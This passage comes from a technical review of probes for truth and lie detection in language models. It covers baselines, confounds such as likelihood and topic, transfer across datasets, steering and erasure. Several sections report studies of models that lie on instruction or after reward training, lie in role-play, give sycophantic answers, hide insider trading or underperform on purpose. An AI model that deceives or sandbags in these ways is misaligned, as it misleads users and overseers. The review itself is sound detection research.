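For truth probes, the equivalent control is to give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. This is informative only if the same cities appear in the training and test sets. If the test cities are new, no probe can predict their random labels, so control accuracy is about 50% for every probe and selectivity adds no information beyond the ordinary score.

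Selectivity also doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or a cue that accompanies it. If wrong answers are long and right ones short, length predicts the real labels but not the random ones, so a probe that uses only length is highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

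### Shuffling labels within groups

The permutation test described for attention heads has the same weakness when the researcher shuffles labels across the whole dataset, because this breaks the labels' link with length, topic and everything else as well as with truth. Shuffling labels only within groups of statements that share a suspected cue, such as topic, keeps the labels' link with that cue.

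1. Group the statements by the suspected cue, such as topic.
2. Shuffle the labels inside each group, so that each topic keeps its share of true statements.
3. Refit the probe, score it against the shuffled labels, and repeat many times.
4. Compare the real score with the range of shuffled scores.

Suppose half the statements are about geography and half about medicine, and 80% of the geography statements and 20% of the medical ones are true. A probe that reads only the topic gets 80% right. Shuffling all the labels together lowers its score to about 50%, so the test would indicate a real signal. Shuffling the labels within each topic leaves the score at about 80%, so a probe would have to score higher than that on the real labels to show a signal beyond topic.

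If every true statement comes from one source and every false one from another, shuffling labels within each source leaves them unchanged. The shuffled score then equals the real one, so the researcher needs new data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might just detect position. The paper therefore shuffles labels among activations from the same position. AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

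The number of shuffles needed depends on their purpose. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages results from ten shuffles to get a baseline for probes of geographical knowledge, but ten would be too few for a significance test.

### Starting vectors and untrained models

A text classifier can use only the features the researcher chose. The model's own starting vectors provide another baseline. The full stop's starting vector is the same in every statement, so the researcher averages the starting vectors of all the tokens and fits a linear probe to the average. This probe adds up one score per token, so it can learn that "not" is more common in false statements, but not that Paris belongs with France.

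Refitting the probe on untrained copies of the model, as in the BERT test described earlier, gives a stricter baseline. Even with random weights, attention mixes earlier words into the activation at the full stop, so a probe there can pick up wording and length. A score above this baseline comes from something the model learned in training, though that may be grammar or word frequency rather than facts.

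### Statements that are likely but false

Likelihood is the hardest of these cues to exclude, because language models learn in pretraining which sentences are likely, and true sentences tend to be more likely than false ones. A text classifier trained on a few thousand statements cannot estimate likelihood well, so the baseline it provides may be too low.

1. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives each statement. The AUROC of this number alone is the likelihood baseline.
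2. Collect false statements that the model finds likely and true ones that it finds unlikely. Popular misconceptions are good candidates for the first group, and facts about obscure subjects for the second. Check the probabilities for each model.
3. Fit the probe on ordinary statements and test it on this collection. If it reads likelihood, its AUROC will be near 0. If it reads truth, its AUROC will be near 1, provided that the model knows the facts.

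A quicker alternative is to fit a linear regression that predicts the probe's scores from log-probability and length, then compute AUROC from the residuals. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used this control for answers to maths and film questions. The regression removes only the score's linear dependence on likelihood, so the collection of likely falsehoods is the stronger test.

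*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that probes detect how likely a statement's text is instead of whether it is true. Its probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, but their scores fell as rewording made the statements less like ordinary text. This doesn't prove that the probes detect likelihood, since rewording makes both true and false statements less likely. The scores may have fallen because the models' representations of facts don't carry over to unfamiliar wording.

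### When truth and another variable coincide exactly

If truth and another variable are perfectly correlated in the training data, no analysis of that data can show which one the probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

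| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the truth and required-answer columns are identical, so a truth probe and a required-answer probe fitted there are the same probe. On rival trials, the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer add up to 1. An AUROC near 0 for truth therefore means an AUROC near 1 for the required answer.

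This happened in a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game through rewards and answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe could not have reached its score by combining the required answer with the user's role, because truth is an exclusive-or of those two and the probe is linear.

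The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The prompt contained the bit, so the experiment shows only that the bit was still linearly readable, not that the model held a belief about it. Fitting on ally trials also doesn't always produce a reversal. For two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969.

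Good accuracy on ally trials doesn't show which variable a probe has learned. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 14 wordings of the instructions, with its weights unchanged. Refitting the probe on ally trials for each wording gave AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted once under a reference wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

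A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 in one case, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

These results help interpret an earlier study, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, in which Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge factual statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly judged 97% of simple affirmative statements under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Separate linear probes for each instruction could predict the answer that the instruction called for, "True" or "False", most accurately around layer 14.

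Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers select the opposite word. This is plausible, but the probes don't establish it. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. The probes could therefore succeed under all three instructions whether the truth direction stays the same or reverses. Applying the honest-instruction probe to activations from the deceptive condition would help to distinguish these possibilities. The AUROC for truth should stay high if the direction is unchanged and fall towards 0 if it has reversed.

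Their second piece of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under honest and deceptive instructions differed most in the early to middle layers, around layers 10–15 in Llama. But these averages combine true and false statements. If a deceptive instruction only made the model represent true statements as false and false ones as true, the average over a balanced dataset would not change. The shift therefore shows that the model represents the two instructions differently, not that it reverses how it represents truth.

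Truth can also coincide closely with the model's own opinion. Lu asked four models whether their answers were correct and kept the confident replies. Lu then fitted directions to separate right from wrong answers in one subject and tested them in the other, using only cases where the model's opinion was mistaken. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed scored above right answers that it rejected. Because these cases were deliberately selected, they don't show how often a probe would fail in practice. A probe that follows a model's mistaken opinions may even be useful for studying what the model has learned, but it shouldn't be called a truth detector.

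### How surrounding text moves the probe

A probe fitted on isolated statements may respond to text that has no bearing on whether they are true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with science questions. One asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and a relevant premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere. They replaced such premises with unrelated ones or random characters and measured

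error = |p(irrelevant premise) − p(no premise)| / |p(real premise) − p(no premise)|

where p is the probability that the probe gives the proposed answer. An error of 1 means that the irrelevant text moved the probe as far as the real premise did.

In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises had an average error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. The best such probe trained with premises had errors of 0.52 and 0.58. This measure ignores the direction of change, so these numbers don't mean that relevant premises were useless. With the real premise, the first probe's average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for answers that followed from it and fell to 0.24 for answers that it contradicted. But researchers can't treat a change after adding a premise as evidence of reasoning until they have compared it with the change from irrelevant text.

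The truth direction itself also depends on context. *How Context Shapes Truth*, a paper at the ACL 2026 conference, measures this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The model receives an instruction to support or refute a statement. For each statement, the paper subtracts the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, and calls the difference v. It then compares v with and without a passage of context:

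θ = arccos[(v_context · v_none) / (‖v_context‖ ‖v_none‖)]

relative size = ‖v_context‖² / ‖v_none‖²

In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle fell to a minimum around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and around layers 20–25 in the two smaller models, but never reached zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than context that agreed with it. Adding context also usually made the vector longer. In the final layer of Llama, the average relative size was above 1 for seven of eight datasets.

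These angles may reflect more than truth. For a true statement, the true completion always supports it and the false one always refutes it, so v also contains the difference between the two instructions. The pairing is reversed for false statements, so averaging v over a balanced set of true and false statements would cancel this difference. The paper instead averages the angles of individual statements, which doesn't remove it. A longer v also doesn't necessarily make statements easier to separate, because the spread within each class may grow too.

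Relevant passages generally changed the vector more than random or irrelevant ones did. Schouten and colleagues often found similar movements from both, but they measured movement along a fixed direction, whereas the first result is based on a direction that is recomputed in each context.

### Changing what counts as "not true"

A probe's boundary also depends on which statements the researcher labels "not true". *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 16 models. Its "not true" class contained false statements, statements about invented names such as the city of Norminsk, statements from fiction, and random noise. The team fitted a linear probe, moved one of these groups into the "true" class, and fitted the probe again on the same activations. The table shows how many of the probe's judgements changed.

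| Domain | True statements | Invented statements | Changed after moving invented | Fictional statements | Changed after moving fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2,768 | 1,752 | 4.8% | 700 | 1.1% |
| Medicine | 2,961 | 1,000 | 12.2% | 804 | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 2,469 | 3,500 | 40.6% | 2,448 | 8.2% |

For word definitions, widening "true" to include the invented group made the probe stop classifying many true statements as true. About four-fifths of the classifications that changed went from true to not true.

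Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. Fictional places and objects probably appear in the training data, and their activations lay far from those of ordinary true and false statements. A linear boundary can be redrawn to put a distant group on its other side with little effect on the rest. Activations for invented statements lay much closer to both ordinary groups, so putting them on the other side required turning the boundary.

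Group size explains part of the difference between domains. In word definitions, the invented statements outnumber the true ones, so they make up most of the "true" class once they are moved into it. But group size cannot explain the medical result, where the invented and fictional groups are similar in size, yet moving the invented statements changed about nine times as many judgements as moving the fictional ones. Wording may still contribute, because the fictional names had different spelling patterns from the other groups, most clearly in word definitions.

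A study should therefore specify what its "not true" class contains and report scores for unfamiliar statements separately. This is especially important when comparing stages of training, because the probe may score a fact the model has not yet learned much like a statement about Norminsk.

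## Trying the probe on other kinds of statement

A probe that separates true statements about cities from false ones may still fail on arithmetic, or on answers the model wrote itself. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. Some think a model has one general truth direction, which a good probe can find, while others think it represents truth separately for each kind of task. Both sides base their case on tests of probes on data unlike their training data.

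### Reading a transfer matrix

The experiment trains one probe on each dataset and tests each probe on every dataset. The AUROC scores form a transfer matrix. The values in this one are invented, but real matrices show the same patterns.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on negated cities | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Negated cities | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
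| Sums | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The diagonal shows each probe's score on new examples from its own dataset, which is roughly the highest score to expect in that column. The probe trained on sums scores only 0.65 on new sums, so the city probe's 0.60 on sums is close to the best we could expect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on new ones under one instruction, so we could learn little from low transfer to those sums.

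A row shows how well one probe works on other kinds of statement. Transfer needn't be symmetrical, or strongest between similar tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on simple city statements, their negations and their conjunctions, but did much worse on two-step sums.

A score of 0.10 means the probe separates the classes well but gets the labels backwards. The polarity direction described earlier can cause this, and so can any other feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Marks and Tegmark showed this for likelihood by training probes on non-factual text that ended in either a very likely or a less likely token. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.95 for Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. The likelihood probes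 were accurate on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. Wording can also contribute. A text-only classifier that Garg trained on city statements got only 35% of the negated ones right.

Some published matrices hide these reversals. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which turns 0.10 into 0.90. No cell can then fall below 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 is not evidence of transfer. Layouts also vary, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the training sets in the columns.

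### Two reasons for failure

A low score off the diagonal may mean that the two datasets share no truth direction. It may also mean that they share one, but the probe learned another direction that separated its training dataset better.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the average activations of true and false statements differ by g along a direction that all datasets share, and by s along another that is specific to each dataset. These directions are all perpendicular, and activations within each class have variance 1 in every direction. A mean-difference probe trained on K datasets together will separate true from false statements in a new dataset by

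separation = g / √(1 + s² / (K g²))

As K grows, the shared parts add up while the specific parts spread over more directions, so the separation approaches g. If g is zero, there is no separation no matter how many datasets the probe trains on. The table compares the AUROC in two cases, calculated from the separation using the earlier formula.

| Training and test data | Shared direction (g = 1, s = 3) | No shared direction (g = 0, s = 3.16) |
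|---|---|---|
| Same single dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One dataset, then another | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Three datasets together, then new examples from those three | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Forty datasets together, then a new dataset | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Training one probe on all the datasets together shows whether any one direction works for all of them. If one does, poor transfer between pairs only means the single-dataset probes missed that direction. If the datasets need opposite directions, joint training will fail too.

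A probe trained jointly on several datasets can succeed even if they share no signal. In the right-hand column, the three datasets share none, yet the joint probe scores 0.90 because the sum of their separate directions works on all three. Detecting a shared signal requires leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing the probe on it.

The number of training sets also matters. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether a single boundary separates a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes that Liu and Chen's team trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. One would expect this improvement from the left-hand column.

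### The case for a general direction

The best evidence for a general truth direction comes from statements that researchers supplied. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons transferred to Spanish translations. Probes transferred better in larger models, and in Llama-2-70B, but not in the 13B model, a common direction separated true from false statements for both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. They concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

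Bürger and colleagues found that their probes handled new topics better than new sentence forms. They trained on affirmative and negated statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. Their classifier, which uses the general direction described earlier, and ordinary logistic regression both got 94% of the left-out statements right. When they tested on sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 75% for their classifier and 70% for logistic regression.

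Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on lies that Llama 3 8B told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The classifier got 95% of 104 clear-cut replies right, against 79% for logistic regression. They later reported 93.8% for their classifier. This is impressive for a classifier trained on one-sentence facts, though the replies came from only 52 prompts.

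In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues argue that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. Their main evidence, the improvement on negated statements described earlier, may partly reflect their choice of one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to "and" and "or" statements on every topic, although "or" was harder on three of the six. These compound statements reused facts from the training data, so they tested transfer to a new sentence form but not to new facts. Bao and colleagues also report transfer to multiple-choice and trivia questions.

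In a control experiment, probes trained on statements about animals had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 when the model had random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The signal the probes detect therefore comes from the model's training, but this control doesn't show that it is the same signal for every topic.

### The case for several notions of truth

The evidence against a general direction comes mainly from models' own answers. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in ten datasets, which included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5. But these probes rarely beat a measure of the model's confidence, the lowest score it gave to any token in its answer. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills,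 such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

Subtracting the confidence baseline is sensible, but the result means different things for different datasets. On TriviaQA, the baseline scored 0.75 and the dataset's own probe scored 0.85. A probe trained on another dataset could score 0.74 and count as a failure, even though it had recovered most of the available signal. On the pronoun dataset Winobias, the baseline scored 0.53 and the dataset's own probe scored 0.92, so failing to beat the baseline there is much stronger evidence against transfer.

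Azizian and colleagues found similar clusters in seven question sets. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not well between those and the biology or mathematics sets. A probe trained on six sets scored much lower on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, and a non-linear probe did no better. The researchers concluded that the model has several irreconcilable "geometries of truth".

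Their results support separate signals but don't rule out a shared one. In the simple model above, with g = 1 and s = 3, a probe trained on six datasets would score only 0.67 on a seventh, while the seventh's own probe would score 0.99. We would therefore expect a large drop even if a weak shared direction existed alongside strong specific ones. A better test is whether the probe beats chance and simple baselines on the left-out dataset.

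Azizian and colleagues also found that training on all seven sets together worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions that overlap with the same sign reinforce each other, so the result fits both cases in the table. They also call cosines below 0.5 near-orthogonal, although two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

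However, the practical problem they identify is real. A probe trained on the other six sets accepted 34% of wrong answers on average at its default cut-off, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter way of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of right answers. Some failures come from the cut-off rather than the direction. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs, and that longer statements have smaller projections onto the general direction. A study of transfer should therefore report accuracy as well as AUROC.

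The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the truth of a supplied statement doesn't depend on the model, whereas the correctness of a model's answer depends on how it handled the task. A model could have one direction for the truth of simple statements and still show arithmetic mistakes and pronoun mistakes in different ways.

### From general to specific

Ying and colleagues propose that both views are right, because directions with different degrees of generality coexist. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and began with five kinds of truth.

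| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on an action | An incorrect verdict on an action |

The ethical set had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each. Another language model wrote the claims for the four smaller sets, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. They presented most claims as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

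Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the other four. This is strong evidence that quite different subjects share a signal, though the transfer scores are slightly inflated because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, the tokens and the type of probe by how well probes transferred within this collection. The probes also transferred well to most of three existing honesty benchmarks, in which models hide insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie in role-play.

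The probe failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One tested sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a sycophantic lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest replies, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement. Restricting the data to questions the model had originally answered correctly made little difference, so mistaken original answers don't explain the failure.

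In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement did what the user asked and a true one counted as a lie. A probe that followed literal truth should score near 0 against these labels, and one that followed the user's request should score near 1. The factual probes scored near 0.5, which suggests that they did neither consistently. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

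Training the probe on all the domains together restored high scores on both datasets. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist even where transfer between pairs fails. That is correct by their definition, since one direction did work on every domain. But the training data included both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so, as they acknowledge, the joint probe might have combined several separate signals, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

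The joint direction also can't represent only literal truth, because it has to score the same sentence differently when the prompt asks for dishonesty. In the five original datasets, a true statement is also what the user asked for. The honesty benchmarks are a better test of a shared signal because they aren't in the joint probe's listed training data. The joint probe did about as well on them as the best single-domain probe.

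To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others. As with the perpendicular probes on attention heads, the five general directions may not be separate signals. The domain-specific directions are more informative because they fail on other domains.

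In another test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the kind of truth it was trained on, but transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on what had been erased. They then fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results, and the directions with the most weight were those shared by three to six domains.

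The spectrum view is the most plausible of the three. It explains why general-knowledge questions cluster together in the work of Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues. Bürger and colleagues also found that city statements remained separable after they removed both the general and the polarity-dependent direction, which fits this view. However, almost any matrix with a mixture of high and low scores would fit a spectrum. The hypothesis will be more useful once it can predict which new kinds of statement a probe will work on.

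### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. This can mislead because cosine weights all directions in activation space equally, while activations vary much more along some than others.

Take the directions θ_A = (1, 3) and θ_B = (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But suppose the test activations have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them. The first coordinate then largely determines both probes' scores, and the correlation between the scores is

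(1 × 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 × 0.01) / (1 × 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 × 0.01) = 0.91 / 1.09 ≈ 0.83

The probes mostly agree, but probes with similar directions can still give opposing scores. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.01 and 1, the probes' scores have a correlation of −0.83.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

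similarity = (θ_A · Σθ_B) / √[(θ_A · Σθ_A)(θ_B · Σθ_B)]

They call this Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine explained 56%. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements.

The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, as in the example. If the test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores closely match the true labels, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with them must also classify well. Computing the similarity requires the test domain's own probe, and therefore labelled data from that domain, which could be used to measure transfer directly.

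### What to require of a universal direction

"Universal" can mean that one direction works for many kinds of statement within a model, or that many models have a similar structure. Bürger and colleagues make both claims, and each needs its own evidence. A study should meet four conditions to support the first claim, and none of the studies above meets all four.

1. Leave out a whole kind of statement, not just a topic, and choose the layer, token, penalty and cut-off without using it. Repeat this for every kind.
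2. Report the AUROC without folding it at 0.5, next to the score of the left-out kind's own probe, a text-only classifier and a likelihood or confidence baseline.
3. Include data in which truth conflicts with likelihood, with the answer the prompt calls for and with the model's own opinion.
4. Repeat the test at several layers and with different instructions.

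## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that works on every kind of statement shows only that true and false statements have different activations. Later layers may not use that difference. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each equal to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate classifies every statement correctly, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the model's answer.

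Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on its output. Activation patching replaces a whole activation, so it tests whether that location in the network matters. Steering and erasure change an activation only along a chosen direction, so they test whether that direction matters.

### Activation patching

Patching needs two prompts that differ in truth and in as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes the last statement true. The test takes three runs:

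1. Run the true prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. Run the false prompt and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
3. Run the false prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. Let the later layers continue as usual and record the same difference.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where the replacement matters. The logarithms help because they still register changes when one of the probabilities is close to 0. To compare maps from different prompts, one can rescale the effect:

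effect = (patched − false) / (true − false)

If the difference is −4 in the false run, +4 in the true run and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

The map for city statements contained the three groups of influential activations described at the start of this report, and they matter for different reasons. Patching the activations over the city's name turns the statement into one about Toronto. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the reply, since multiplying them by the model's output matrix gives top-ranked words like "true" and "TRUE". Only the group over the statement's last word and full stop is a candidate for the truth signal. Marks and Tegmark used the last layer of this group, layer 15, for their probes.

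A positive result shows that the patched activation can shift the answer, but not which information in it does so. The activation at the full stop might encode that the statement is true, or it might encode that the city is in Canada, which a later layer then compares with the statement. One way to tell is to patch in the full-stop activation from an unrelated true statement, such as "The city of Lyon is in France." If the answer still shifts towards "TRUE", the activation probably encodes that the statement is true. As a control, patching from another false statement should not shift the answer.

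A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the model may carry the same information at another token, in which case replacing one activation changes little. Patching an activation from the false run into the true run tests whether the model depends on that activation, but a second copy can hide the effect in this test too.

### Steering along the direction

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the probe's direction was what mattered. They fitted probes on one dataset, such as the city statements, and then steered the model while it judged Spanish translations. For a false translation, they added the direction to the activations over the last word and full stop, and for a true one they subtracted it. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's score from that of the average false activation to that of the average true one. Their measure of success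 was

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. For the opposite change, the roles of true and false are swapped.

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
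| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These are large effects for a direction learned from a different topic. But the comparison between the two types of probe is not quite fair, because the scaling gives logistic regression a shorter push. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean difference is (2, 0), while the scaled push along the corrected direction is about (1.22, −0.98). This push has a length of 1.56 instead of 2 and covers only 61% of the distance between the class means. With thousands of coordinates, the two directions can be much further apart and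 the push much shorter. Some of the gap between 0.13 and 0.77 may therefore come from the shorter push.

The last two rows, which cover the likelihood probes from the previous section, raise a more serious problem. These probes were trained on non-factual text and often classified statements badly, yet the mean-difference direction from that text still had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because likely translations are usually true. Negated translations would be a better test, since the likely statements among them are usually false.

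Steering also needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because any large enough push disturbs a model. Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes this control for a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, pushing an activation along this direction by 0.9 times the activation's typical length raised the share of replies that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%. Random directions had no such effect unless the push was longer than the activation.

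However, only 30% of the steered replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start its reply with the same words, without changing its activations, produced about as many refusals. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond the first words of the reply.

Steering along the direction that separated right from wrong answers in the same model had no clear effect. Pushing forwards and backwards had similar effects, and the few answers that changed came mostly from the same handful of questions. If the model used this direction, reversing the push should reverse the effect. Kazei points out that the model can always refuse, but it needs a particular fact to answer correctly. No single direction can supply a missing fact, so steering tests a truth direction more fairly when the model only has to reply "TRUE" or "FALSE".

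Researchers should also steer on questions the model already answers correctly. After Kazei's push towards refusal, only 57% of such answers stayed right. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a clearer example. Its models read a list that assigns tasks to names, then some distracting text, and must recall the task for one name. When a probe disagreed with the model's choice, the researchers steered the model towards the probe's. In a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for random directions of equal length. In a version from early in training, it corrected 56 of 298 errors, but accuracy on all 400 trials fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. If both figures describe the same trials, steering broke about 63 of the 102 answers that had been right.

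In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, steering failed even with the probe that perfectly recovered the secret bit in the game with allies and rivals. Adding the probe's direction at four strengths, with 1,000 trials at each, produced no truthful answers to rivals. The model had given none before steering either, so the experiment could detect only an increase. A null result like this applies only to the strengths, layer and token tested. It is more informative in a model that sometimes answers truthfully, because steering could then raise or lower the rate of truthful answers.

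A positive result doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction, a point Ravulapalli and Chadha make about their repairs. Later layers may respond to a push that would never occur in normal operation. Keeping the push no longer than the distance between the class means reduces this risk.

### Erasing the direction

Erasure tests whether the model needs a direction. For a direction u of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation x with

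x − (u · x)u

which sets its component along u to zero. To erase several perpendicular directions at once, one puts them in the columns of a matrix V and uses x − VVᵀx, the operation that *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies to a signal about cause and effect.

A single erasure may not last, because later layers can write the same information back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give up their answers, erases the capitulation direction at three points in every layer to address this. It generates answers with and without erasure using the same code, then compares them only on questions the model initially got right in both conditions. Otherwise, a change in the initial answers could look like a change in how often the model gives them up. As another control, the paper erases a direction that failed validation. If this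 also changed behaviour, erasure would be doing general damage.

It also helps to check that the procedure removes what it should. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) does this by erasing the direction of the true token on 116 prompts that Minerva-7B completes truthfully. The model still gave the true answer on 17 prompts, compared with 113 after a random direction of equal length was erased. The paper rightly treats this as a check on the method, since erasing a token's direction should stop the model from producing that token.

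The choice of outcome measure also matters. When Vicidomini removed the truth direction from later feed-forward outputs, the probe's AUROC rose slightly. The rise was real, since removing a random direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. But it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the signal, because Vicidomini measured the effect on the probe's score.

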